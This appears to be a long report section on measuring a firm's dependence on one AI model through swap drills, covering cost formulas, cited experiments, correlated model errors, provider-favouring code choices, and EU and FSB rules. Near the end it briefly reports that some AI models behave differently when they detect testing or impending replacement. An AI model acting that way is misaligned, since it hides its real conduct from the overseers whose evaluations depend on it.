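Suppose preparing costs a team $20,000, and an unprepared cutoff would cost it $60,000 more than a prepared one. Preparing is worthwhile if the team thinks the chance of a cutoff is above one in three. A team that spent the $20,000 to prepare for 12 November didn't need the preparation that day, but it may still have a tested second model for the next outage or retirement. Teams that waited saved the money but still don't know what a switch would cost them.

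## Can swap results be turned into a measure of dependence?

A drill takes up engineers' hours, reduces output, adds work for staff, and perhaps leaves a small, lasting drop in quality. Combining these effects into one figure would let the company compare workflows and decide which to make easier to move to another model. There is no accepted way to do this, so the formula below is only a proposal.

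### Adding up the losses

The figure is what the company would lose over a stated period if the incumbent went away and a named replacement took over:

D = E + H + V × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_R) + V × g × (T − R)

E is the cost of engineering, including tests and approvals, and H is the cost of extra human work. V is the value of a normal day's output, and ℓ₁ is the share of it lost on the first day. Recovery takes R days, after which a lasting gap, g, remains until the period ends on day T. Dividing D by V × T gives the loss as a share of normal output.

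Suppose a parts seller's agent answers customers' requests for quotes and brings in $10,000 of profit a day. A replacement model loses 20% of that on the first day. As engineers repair the workflow, the loss falls in a straight line to 2% over 30 days and stays there for the rest of the year.

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | | $25,000 |
| Extra human work | | $12,000 |
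| Output lost during recovery | 11% on average × $10,000 × 30 days | $33,000 |
| Lasting gap | 2% × $10,000 × 335 days | $67,000 |
| Total | | $137,000 |

The workflow would normally yield $3.65 million in a year, so the loss is 3.75% of annual output. That percentage means little without the period, because the loss is 23% of output ($70,000) over the first 30 days but 2.6% ($283,000) over three years. A company worried about a month-long interruption would therefore report a very different figure for the same swap than one worried about a permanent withdrawal.

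Each loss should go into only one part of the formula. If a clerk rescues a quote that the replacement got wrong, the company keeps the sale, so the formula should count only the cost of the clerk's time. Late work has to be priced by the cost of the delay. An invoice paid three days late may incur a small fee, and counting its full value would greatly overstate the invoice agent's importance. The formula leaves out any difference in the models' fees, which the company can report beside the total.

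More than half of the $137,000 comes from the 2% gap. If the gap exists because the incumbent is better at quoting, it costs $73,000 over the whole year, including the recovery period, and the remaining $64,000 is the switching cost. A measure of dependence should include both, because the company incurs both when it loses the incumbent, but better preparation would reduce only the $64,000.

### Extrapolating from a short drill

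A two-day drill at the parts seller would record about $3,900 of lost profit, less than 3% of the yearly total. If the first day's loss repeated every day for a year, the loss would be $730,000, more than five times the yearly total.

The missing information is the recovery time, which can't be estimated from two days of results. If recovery took 300 days instead of 30, the loss over the first two days would be about $4,000 instead of $3,900, a difference that ordinary variation in sales would hide. But the loss over the year would be $380,000 instead of $137,000.

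The straight line is also a guess. If engineers fixed the worst problems first, so that the loss above 2% halved every five days, the output lost in the first month would be about $19,000 instead of $33,000.

Engineers have little reason to repair anything in a two-day drill, since the incumbent model returns on the third day. If the company can't run a longer drill, its engineers can keep retuning the replacement on a copy of the workflow, logging their hours and rerunning the same requests each week to see how fast the loss falls. That won't measure how quickly staff adapt, so the company should report a range. In this example, the total is $123,000 with the faster recovery and $164,000 if a straight-line recovery takes 60 days.

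### Separating model quality from fit

To find out how much of a loss better preparation could remove, the company can test both models in two workflows, one built for each. Suppose these are the percentages of quotes they get right:

| | Workflow built for the incumbent | Workflow built for the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90 | 81 |
| Replacement | 80 | 89 |

Swapping the model without changing the workflow lowers the score by 10 points. The replacement regains 9 of them in a workflow built for it, so those 9 points come from how well the workflow fits the model. The remaining point is the difference between the two models when each has its own workflow.

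This reading depends on the incumbent's score in the other workflow, which a company might not think to test. Suppose the incumbent scored 98 there instead of 81. The new workflow would then be better for both models, and the incumbent would lead by 9 points in one workflow and 10 in the other. Nearly all of the original gap would come from model quality, and the company should use the new workflow with its incumbent. This can happen in practice, as in Wang and colleagues' coding tests, where an editing tool developed for one model also helped a much larger one.

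With all four scores, the company can calculate both parts. If S(A, a) is the incumbent's score in its own workflow and S(B, a) is the replacement's score there, with b for the replacement's workflow, then:

Quality = ½ × {[S(A, a) − S(B, a)] + [S(A, b) − S(B, b)]}

Fit = ½ × {[S(A, a) − S(B, a)] − [S(A, b) − S(B, b)]}

The scores in the table give 1 point for quality and 9 for fit. If each score comes from 400 separate requests, both results have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The effect of fit is clear, but the company can't tell whether the incumbent is the better model.

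Building the second workflow is expensive because it requires all the work of a retuned swap. Engineers who have spent a year on the incumbent's prompts and a week on the replacement's will also underestimate how well the replacement could perform. But once both workflows exist, running the incumbent in the new one takes only one more test.

### How the result depends on the substitute

The same incumbent model can look essential or unimportant depending on what replaces it. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared replacing the model behind an agent with removing the agent. They built teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents for four kinds of task: crafting items in a Minecraft-like game, office work, research questions and programming problems. To replace a model, they put the open model GPT-OSS-120B behind one role and kept that role's prompt and tools, a raw swap of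 one part of a workflow. They then averaged the effect of each change over every combination of the other agents being changed or left alone.

| | Agent removed | Agent's model replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of the effect on success | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Cases in which success rose | 9% | 46% |
| Effect for the orchestrator | −16 to −34 points | −4 to +3 points |

The orchestrator assigns the subtasks and writes the final answer. The teams did much worse without one, but they barely needed GPT-5.4 in that role. In the programming team, only the coder could edit the solution, and removing it lowered success by over 60 points in the teams that had no orchestrator. Replacing the coder's model, by contrast with the orchestrator's, also lowered success in all four ways of organizing the team. A company that lists its critical workflows therefore knows which roles it can't do without,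 but it still has to test whether those roles need a particular model.

These results probably understate what a company would lose by switching models. The agents' original prompts were mostly short role descriptions that hadn't been tailored to a particular model through a year of repairs, so there was little tailoring to lose. Each estimate used only 100 tasks, so many of the small gains and losses may be noise.

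Lu and colleagues also tried five different substitutes in crafting teams that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With three agents replaced, teams using Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to the original success rate. Those using three Qwen models fell 5 to 6 points below it, although one Qwen model had four times as many parameters as the Llama model. The smallest substitute, Llama 3.2 3B, did almost nothing useful, so switching an agent to it was much like removing the agent. A company that tested only Llama 3.2 3B would therefore conclude that it depended heavily on Gemini, but testing only Llama 3.1 8B would lead it to conclude that it did not.

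The direction of the swap matters as well, as Goyal and Ray's retained-performance ratios for inherited notes showed.

The figure for dependence should therefore name the replacement, as in D(A→B). If a company is free to choose, what it stands to lose is the lowest figure among the alternatives it could really use:

Dependence on A = the lowest D(A→B) over all usable alternatives B

The alternatives to the current model include giving the work back to people. They exclude the provider's other models if the worry is that the provider itself will withdraw. A company that tests many replacements and reports the lowest figure will tend to underestimate its dependence, because the lowest of several uncertain estimates is usually low partly by luck. Retesting the chosen model on new requests removes most of that bias.

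The result can also depend on how success is measured. Lu and colleagues replaced the models behind the agents in a medical consultation system. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score on ethics questions by 6 points. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8. Combining these effects into a single dollar total would require putting a price on an ethics point, so where qualities like ethics matter, it is better to report them separately.

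### Workflows that rely on one another

When a provider withdraws a model, every workflow that uses it is affected at once, so adding up the results of separate drills can give the wrong total.

Adding up the results of separate swaps can understate or overstate the effect of replacing several models at once. Suppose the parts seller has a second agent that checks stock for each quote. Replacing the model behind the quoting agent costs $137,000, and replacing the one behind the stock agent costs $60,000. Replacing both together might cost $260,000 rather than $197,000, because the same two engineers have to repair both workflows and each repair takes longer. The sum can also be too high. If pricing errors would spoil 20% of quotes and stock errors 10%, and the two are independent, together they would spoil 28% rather than 30%, because some quotes would contain both.

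The experiments with teams of agents suggest that the first mistake can be large. Lu and colleagues found that replacing one agent's model left the success rate unchanged or raised it in 15 of 16 set-ups. They had picked the agent whose replacement looked most promising in earlier tests, so this is close to a best case. Replacing every agent's model lowered the success rate by 18% to 22% in two of the set-ups. In repeat experiments with teams built on three other models, replacing every agent's model always made the results worse.

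One-at-a-time tests also mislead when two agents or workflows can do the same work. In the office tasks, two agents had identical roles, and the team lost almost nothing when either was removed because the other did its work. Someone who tested each alone would conclude that the team needed neither. A company has the same problem if two workflows back each other up and both run on the incumbent.

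The company therefore needs to test the workflows together to get the total. If it also wants to know how much each one contributes, it can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. For two workflows, the share of the first is

½ × {D(1) + [D(1 and 2) − D(2)]}

A workflow's share is the average of what it adds to the switching cost when only its model is replaced and what it adds when the other workflow's model has already been replaced. At the parts seller, the quoting agent's share is ½ × ($137,000 + $200,000), or $168,500, and the stock agent's is $91,500. The two shares add up to the full $260,000.

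The method soon becomes impractical, since ten workflows have 1,023 combinations. Lu and colleagues found that changing one agent at a time usually ranked the agents in a similar order to testing every combination, and used between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. The ranking was much less reliable in the office tasks with duplicate agents. A company with ten workflows could reasonably run eleven drills, one for each workflow and one for all of them together. The difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses shows how much the workflows affect one another. Because a joint drill on live work could stop the business, most companies would have to run it on copies.

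### Repeating drills and checking forecasts

A company can't tell whether it is becoming more dependent just by comparing D from one year to the next, because several other things change at the same time. Sales grow, replacement models get better, engineers reuse prompts from the last drill, and staff get used to the disruption. Expressing the loss as a share of output removes only the effect of sales.

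A fixed reference model would help separate changes in the workflow from improvements in newer models. Suppose the parts seller keeps a copy of an open model that no provider can retire, and runs it each year on the same stored requests in the current workflow, with no retuning. If it scores 80 in the first year and 76 in the second, the workflow has become harder for another model to take over. If the newest replacement scores 86 in the second year, the company's practical position has improved even though its workflow has become more specialized. The company should report both results, and it needs enough requests to be sure a four-point fall is real.

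Uncertainty also limits comparisons of the total between years. If each year's D has a margin of error of 1% of output, the change between two years has a margin of about 1.4%, so a fall from 3.75% to 3% could easily be due to chance.

A company can use real withdrawals to check whether its drills give the right answer. Before a scheduled retirement, it writes down its forecast for each part of D and a range that it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the total. Afterwards, it compares each part and the total with the actual results. If engineering costs $25,000 as expected but recovery takes 60 days instead of 30, the company should increase only the recovery time in its next forecast.

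A company can test a forecast only against the kind of event the forecast covers. An outage tests the forecast for the first few days, and a retirement with six months' notice tests the one for a planned move. The Pentagon's gradual removal of Claude could not have tested a forecast of sudden loss. The company also has to estimate what it would have earned with the incumbent model, for example from a similar product line whose agent runs on another model.

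One company will see few such events, so a good record proves little at first. A forecaster whose 80% ranges were right only 60% of the time would still get the first three events all right about one time in five. Companies could learn faster by sharing their forecasts and results, though they may not want competitors or providers to know how hard it would be for them to leave.

### Cheaper indicators

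A provider's share of a company's AI spending is a poor measure of dependence, though a company may prefer it because drills are expensive and this share can be calculated from bills. Suppose the parts seller spends $9,000 a month on a coding model and $1,000 on the quoting model. Its programmers could move to a different coding model in a day, so almost none of its dependence comes from the model that accounts for 90% of its spending. Spending measures how much a company uses a model and what the provider charges, neither of which shows how well another model would do the work.

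Counting critical services has a similar weakness. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023) points out that one critical service can matter more to a bank than three others do, and recommends no single method of assessing concentration. A count of services or providers is still quick and shows where to look first.

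Financial authorities have found dependence on AI providers hard to measure. The FSB (2025) names criticality, concentration and substitutability as vulnerabilities when financial institutions rely on a few AI providers. It distinguishes direct indicators of a vulnerability from proxies, which give only indirect evidence. Public data such as patents and job advertisements can show that firms are adopting AI, but often not whether the AI is critical to their main business. Surveys may not be enough either, because judging criticality requires knowing how the AI fits into a firm's operations and which providers, models and training data the sector shares. Fewer than half of the authorities surveyed collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The FSB advises using several indicators together.

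Another shortcut is to ask an AI model to predict the result of a test. Lu and colleagues had several models predict how a team would do with some of its agents removed, then ran the smaller teams to check. On the crafting tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the models predicted success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 predicted no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Predicting the results of a set of tests cost about $3, while running the tests cost $213. These tests removed agents and did not swap their models, but they give a company little reason to trust a model's estimate of how well the company would manage without that model.

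Indicators that are easy to collect are more useful for deciding which workflows to drill. A company could estimate the share of profit or essential work that runs through each model, ask staff how long a replacement would take, and drill the workflows where both are high. It should also drill one or two that look safe, to check whether the indicators missed something.

### What financial regulators ask for

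European banks and insurers must plan for losing a supplier whether or not they measure their dependence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, covers financial firms' use of outside computing services. It isn't specific to AI, but it would probably cover a rented model that supports an important function. For services that support critical or important functions, firms need exit strategies that let them leave without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming the quality of client service. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. The plans must be "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically.

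The article on exit plans sets no pass mark for such a test and doesn't require a live swap, so a bank might test only the export of its prompts and data. A swap drill would test more, but the parts seller's swap, with a 20% loss on the first day, would clearly fail a requirement to leave without disruption.

Contracts for these services must also include a transition period in which the provider keeps supplying the service while the customer moves. If the parts seller could retune the replacement during that period, before switching, it might avoid most of the recovery loss and the extra human work. Its total would then be about $98,000, plus the cost of running two models for a while, compared with $137,000 after a sudden loss. A company needs both figures, because a provider that fails or loses its licence may be unable to keep supplying the service during the transition.

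The FSB draws much the same distinction. It advises firms to test exit strategies "to the extent possible", but considers these strategies unlikely to help in a short, severe disruption, when firms need business continuity measures such as a fallback. It adds that a service is more substitutable if a firm can leave the provider quickly, but that for some services this may be impossible without excessive cost or risk.

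The European Union uses substitutability in a more exact sense when deciding which providers are critical to the whole financial sector. Supervisors must consider whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones, and how much money, time and added risk a migration would involve. These criteria correspond fairly closely to parts of the formula. A lack of alternatives shows up as a large lasting gap with every replacement, and a difficult migration shows up as high engineering costs and a long recovery. The regulation has no method for combining the criteria into a number. Separately, before signing a contract for an important service, firms must consider whether the provider is "not easily substitutable" and weigh the costs and benefits of other solutions.

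DORA has applied since January 2025, but the law firm Katten reports significant gaps between what the rules intend and what happens in practice. Drill results could give supervisors firmer evidence than a written plan, but only if firms used the same period, the same kind of replacement and the same definition of lost output. Otherwise, a bank that tested a planned move over three years would look far less dependent than one that tested a sudden loss over a month.

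A firm with a high figure also doesn't have to leave its provider. The FSB accepts that relying on a market-leading provider may be less risky than using several providers or doing the work in-house. If the parts seller earns $200,000 a year more with its current model than it would with any model that is easier to replace, it is sensible to accept a possible loss of $137,000.

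## What do swap drills miss?

The parts seller's $137,000 includes only losses a drill can record. Staff can keep some losses out of the record, and managers can avoid drilling the workflows where losses would be largest. Other losses appear only when people have no AI at all, or when many companies have to switch together.

### Work that waits until the drill ends

If staff know when the incumbent model will return, they can postpone difficult work until then. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a diary study in which knowledge workers went without language models for four days. Some dropped tasks or waited until they could use a model again. Staff could not wait like this if a model were withdrawn permanently.

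At the invoice company, postponed work can disappear from the results. Suppose 280 invoices arrive during a two-day drill. The incumbent would have sent 28 of them to the clerks, but the replacement sends 84. The clerks handle 44 and leave 40 for later. When the incumbent returns, it processes those 40 without the clerks. At ten minutes an invoice, the replacement created more than nine hours of extra work for the clerks, but the log shows less than three. The company can capture the missing hours by requiring clerks to finish every invoice the replacement referred, even after the incumbent is back.

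Small repairs are harder to catch, because a clerk who corrects a date in ten seconds won't stop to log it. But the accounting system keeps its own history of edits. If clerks normally correct 20 entries a week and correct 90 during the drill, the company can see that the log is incomplete.

Many banks run a similar exercise with people, requiring employees in sensitive jobs to take two weeks off in a row each year while a colleague does their work. This tends to expose frauds that need daily attention and tasks that only the absent employee understands. Most work can't wait two weeks, and a swap drill should likewise last longer than the longest delay that suppliers will tolerate. But everyone knows when the employee will return, so mandatory leave is better at exposing hidden work than at measuring the cost of losing someone for good.

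Research on unexpected deaths comes closer to measuring that cost. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to compare about 34,000 small firms in which a worker died with similar firms in which nobody did. They excluded workers who had spent time in hospital or had a long illness in the previous five years, since those deaths might have been expected. Colleagues of the workers who died earned about 0.6% more in the following year and were more likely to stay, whereas a death would not affect colleagues' pay if firms could replace workers easily. The gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died.

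From these changes, Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. Surveys of what firms spend on recruitment, hiring and training typically give about one month's pay, or 8% of a year's salary. The higher estimates also include the cost of keeping the remaining staff and the loss of what the dead worker knew about that particular job. They depend on an economic model of how firms set wages, and the 65% figure allows for the possibility that the remaining staff earned more because they worked longer hours.

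Replacing a model differs from replacing a clerk, who has to learn the job, because engineers can copy a retuned prompt in seconds. But a drill log, like the surveys, misses any hours and bills that nobody thought to write down. The company should also check overtime, staff departures and any pay rise for the one engineer who understands the prompts.

### Workflows that nobody drills

Unexpected deaths also avoid a selection bias in ordinary departures. Firms choose whom to dismiss and workers choose when to resign, so ordinary departures may be poor evidence about the workers a firm most needs. Swap drills have the same bias because managers have good reasons to exclude workflows whose failure would stop the business, which means the results come mostly from less important workflows.

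Suppose a company has ten workflows, and losing the incumbent model would cost $50,000 in each of eight and $500,000 in each of the other two. If managers run drills on only the eight cheaper ones and assume the others are similar, they will estimate a total of $500,000. The true total is $1.4 million, before counting any effects the workflows have on one another.

Choosing three of the ten workflows at random would remove the managers' influence, but it would miss both critical ones 47% of the time. It would be better to test the two critical workflows on copies and choose at random among the other eight for live drills. If a critical workflow is too complicated to copy, the company should report what share of its profit the drills leave out, because the other eight workflows might bring in only a fifth of the profit.

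### Whether people can still do the work

A swap always leaves the staff with a working model, so it can't show whether they could manage without one. Even if the clerks still know how to process invoices by hand, they might not have the time. At ten minutes each, 3,000 invoices a month take 500 hours, which is full-time work for more than three people.

Experiments disagree about how quickly AI use weakens people's own performance. In one reading test in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant solved 76% of the final problems after losing it, compared with 89% for people who had never had one. A review, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), describes a larger trial of almost a thousand school pupils. Those who could use a GPT-4 tutor as much as they liked got practice grades 48% higher than other pupils, but scored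 17% lower in an exam without it.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm in a randomized experiment. After working on a problem, participants answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI earlier did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. However, because the questions were about the same problem, they tested memory more than the ability to solve a new one.

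Evidence from workplaces is also mixed. The review reports that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gain when their AI system was down. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in software developers' output over a short period after Italy banned ChatGPT, though less experienced developers improved.

The best-known sign of lost skill comes from an observational study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies, discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). After AI assistance became routine, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. But the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. The study is a reason to check for lost skill, but it doesn't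 establish that the doctors lost any.

These studies provide little evidence about a clerk who last processed a full day's invoices two years ago. The company can measure clerks' remaining skill by giving them a set of old invoices every quarter and recording their speed and accuracy without AI. Having clerks do a random 5% of current invoices by hand would also give them practice, and would take about 25 hours a month. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this trade-off for workers who are less productive than the AI. Involving them more lowers output now but preserves skill that the firm may need later. It is not known whether 5% is enough practice. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skill.

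### Users who have learned the old model

People learn to word requests for a particular model. If they keep those habits after a swap, the replacement may do worse than it eventually could. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a randomized experiment with 1,893 people. Each participant had at least ten tries at reproducing a picture with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which one they were using. Software scored how closely each result resembled the original.

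The DALL-E 3 group did better, partly because they wrote different prompts. To separate the two causes, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3:

Model effect = (new model, old prompts) − (old model, old prompts)

Prompting effect = (new model, new prompts) − (new model, old prompts)

The model accounted for 51% of the improvement and the change in prompts for 49%. A company that replayed stored requests would therefore have seen only about half the gain. Automatic rewriting did not replace learning. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, which reduced the improvement by 58%.

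The experiment took place in December 2023, and participants saw the result of each attempt almost immediately. Staff who learn of a mistake weeks later will probably adapt more slowly. Text conversations show signs of relearning too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had settled by their last sessions with GPT-3.5 but varied again in their first sessions with GPT-4. They chose when to move, so the new model may not be the only reason for the change.

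Users also change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 people try each of two models for writing emails. Everyone starts with a routine email. Those who get an unusable draft stop, those who get an adequate one ask for another routine email, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
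| Success on routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Success on second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at both kinds of email, yet its success rate on the second requests is 11.1 points lower. With the old model's mix of requests, it would have scored 87.8%, 4.4 points higher than the old model, but the harder mix it received lowers its score by 15.6 points. The new model would therefore score higher than the old one in a replay but lower in a live trial, however many people took part.

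To avoid this confusion, a company can report the success rate for each kind of task and how many of each kind people attempted. Li also points out the opposite problem, that people who have learned not to give the old model difficult work may never discover that the new one can do it. In a two-week drill, the company could ask some staff to try tasks they had stopped giving the old model.

Averages can also hide which staff are worse off. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, argues that one update can help some people while disrupting the habits of others. Separate results for each team would show whether a small average loss comes from large losses for a few people.

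### A replacement with the same faults

A replacement that makes the same mistakes as the incumbent can look like a perfect substitute. This happens most easily in a replay, where the scorer compares the replacement's entries with the ones the company finally booked. If nobody noticed an error by the incumbent, the scorer will count the same error by the replacement as correct.

Suppose the incumbent made five unnoticed errors in 100 invoices. Replacement X repeats four of them and gets everything else right, so it is correct on 96 invoices but matches the ledger on 99. Replacement Y makes none of the five errors and one new one, so it is correct on 99 invoices but matches the ledger on only 94. The replay would rank X above Y, although Y is more accurate. To prevent this, people have to check a random sample of booked entries against the original invoices, including entries where both models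 agree.

Models often make the same mistakes, at least on test questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement would happen by chance because each question had only three wrong options, and a few questions were faulty or depended on a document the models didn't have. But the agreement was strong enough to make voting ineffective, with the majority answer right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

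A company that replaces one leading model with another may keep many of the same errors, even if it changes providers. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Google's Gemini than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, although models with shared characteristics also tended to agree.

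Adding more backup models protects a workflow less than results for pairs of models suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%. Routing or voting could not have solved those 17 problems, because no model answered them correctly.

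Coding tests give a slightly more encouraging result. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), four models each completed 43 of 61 tasks. Of each model's 18 failures, 10 were on tasks that all four failed. Excluding tasks that no model in the study could do, the failures of a typical pair of models overlapped by only 20%.

A company can use the outputs of candidate models to look for a backup with different faults. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

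[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

When two texts share many patterns, adding the second makes the compressed file only slightly longer, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation on scrambled texts to remove similarities due only to shared characters. They then tested whether distant pairs shared fewer errors on ten unrelated question sets. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant.

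The relationship is fairly weak, with a correlation of −0.22 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, so the method is better for shortlisting replacements than for choosing one. The company still has to run the candidates on its own invoices and count how often each repeats the incumbent's errors. It should report that count separately from the switching cost, because a replacement can keep the business running during an outage and still make the same errors.

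### When many companies switch at once

A drill moves only one customer, which adds little load for the replacement's provider. If the incumbent's provider withdrew a model or failed, thousands of customers would want to move in the same week.

A customer with 0.01% of the market could run a perfect swap drill every month without learning whether the other providers have room for everyone who might switch at once. Suppose provider A handles 50% of a market's requests, B handles 30% and C handles 20%, and B and C could each take on a fifth more work than they have now. If all of A's customers had to switch at once, B and C together would have room for only 10% of the market, and four-fifths of the requests from A's customers would go unserved.

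The shares are invented, and a real shortage would depend on how quickly the providers could add computers and how many requests customers could do without. Even customers who found capacity might face higher prices and strict usage limits. They would also compete for engineers and for places in any recertification queue. Running an open model wouldn't necessarily avoid the shortage, since many companies would try to rent the same hardware.

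The best protection for a single company is a contract that reserves capacity with the second provider. The company can test the reservation by sending its full workload without warning. But a provider could promise the same spare capacity to several customers, so these reservations also need checking across the market. A regulator could compare the total capacity promised with the capacity that exists, or run a joint exercise in which many firms switch on the same day.

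Even with enough capacity, companies that all choose the same replacement may make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) explores this in simulated financial markets. Capable models from different developers made more correlated errors than weak models from the same developer. When the models received misleading information, prices strayed five to seven times further from their correct values than in a market with only random noise. Constraints in real markets could weaken or strengthen this effect, but a drill at one trading firm would not reveal it.

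### What the old model leaves behind

Replacing a model doesn't undo its past decisions. Suppose the invoice company's coding agent, running on a Google model, wrote the program that reads scanned invoices and made it depend on Google's document service. In a drill, the company swaps the model and the program keeps running, so the log shows no cost. If the company later had to stop using all Google services, it would have to rewrite the program.

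Some models choose their own provider's services more often than other models do. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this with 20 kinds of Python programming task, such as storing files or transcribing speech, for which several providers offer a suitable service. They compared ten models linked to Amazon, Google, IBM, Alibaba or OpenAI and its partner Microsoft with three models from companies whose services were not in the test. The bias is the difference between how often the linked model and the three independent ones chose the linked provider:

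Bias = (linked model's share for its provider) − (independent models' share for the same provider)

This comparison matters because any model might choose Amazon often simply because Amazon's services are popular. In 15,600 answers to single requests, six of the ten linked models showed a significant bias. Catal and colleagues also had agents build 2,000 small projects of ten files each, and compared the files that matched the single requests. These are the three largest biases, in percentage points:

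| Model | Single request | Agent building a project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 7.9 | 18.2 |

An early choice often reappeared in later files that had no technical need for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file of 75.6% of its projects, and in those projects it chose Google for 90.3% of the later, unrelated files. Some of that may reflect a general preference for Google rather than the influence of the first file. Catal and colleagues stress that they measured what the models chose, not why. The tests covered only Python, and the competing services were not identical.

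Giving models a list of documented options did not reliably reduce their bias. In agent projects, Nova Pro's bias fell from 51.0 to 10.6 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6. A company could instead name the permitted services in its instructions and have the harness reject code that uses others. For existing programs, it can list every outside service they call, then block all of the incumbent provider's services on a copy of its systems. That would measure dependence on the provider as a whole, not only on its model.

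### Scores that people try to improve

If a company publishes its dependence score or ties bonuses to it, managers gain a reason to improve the number without making the model easier to replace. They could hold drills in quiet weeks, prepare only the workflow due for testing, or report the loss over three years instead of 30 days. A manager who wants money for a second provider could instead make the loss look large.

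Setting a target for AI use can distort behaviour. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a company that had set its employees a quota for using AI and then lowered it. Repeated or off-task requests accounted for about 90% of the drop in use that followed, which suggests that employees had been making pointless requests to meet the quota. Sales rose after the change. A dependence score is harder to fake than a count of requests, but managers control more of the conditions under which it is measured.

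A provider that knew which requests a drill would use could also distort the score by tuning its model to them, making the replacement look better than it would on ordinary work. Some AI models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested or face replacement, so a drill may not reflect how they behave at other times.

To limit gaming, the company can fix the period, the replacement and the definition of lost output before anyone sees a result. Someone who doesn't answer to the workflow's manager should choose the date and keep the test requests secret. That person should also compare the forecasts with what happens in real outages and retirements, because managers can't choose when those occur. If a workflow scores well in every drill and then loses three days' work in an outage, the company should check how the drills were run before trusting the next score.
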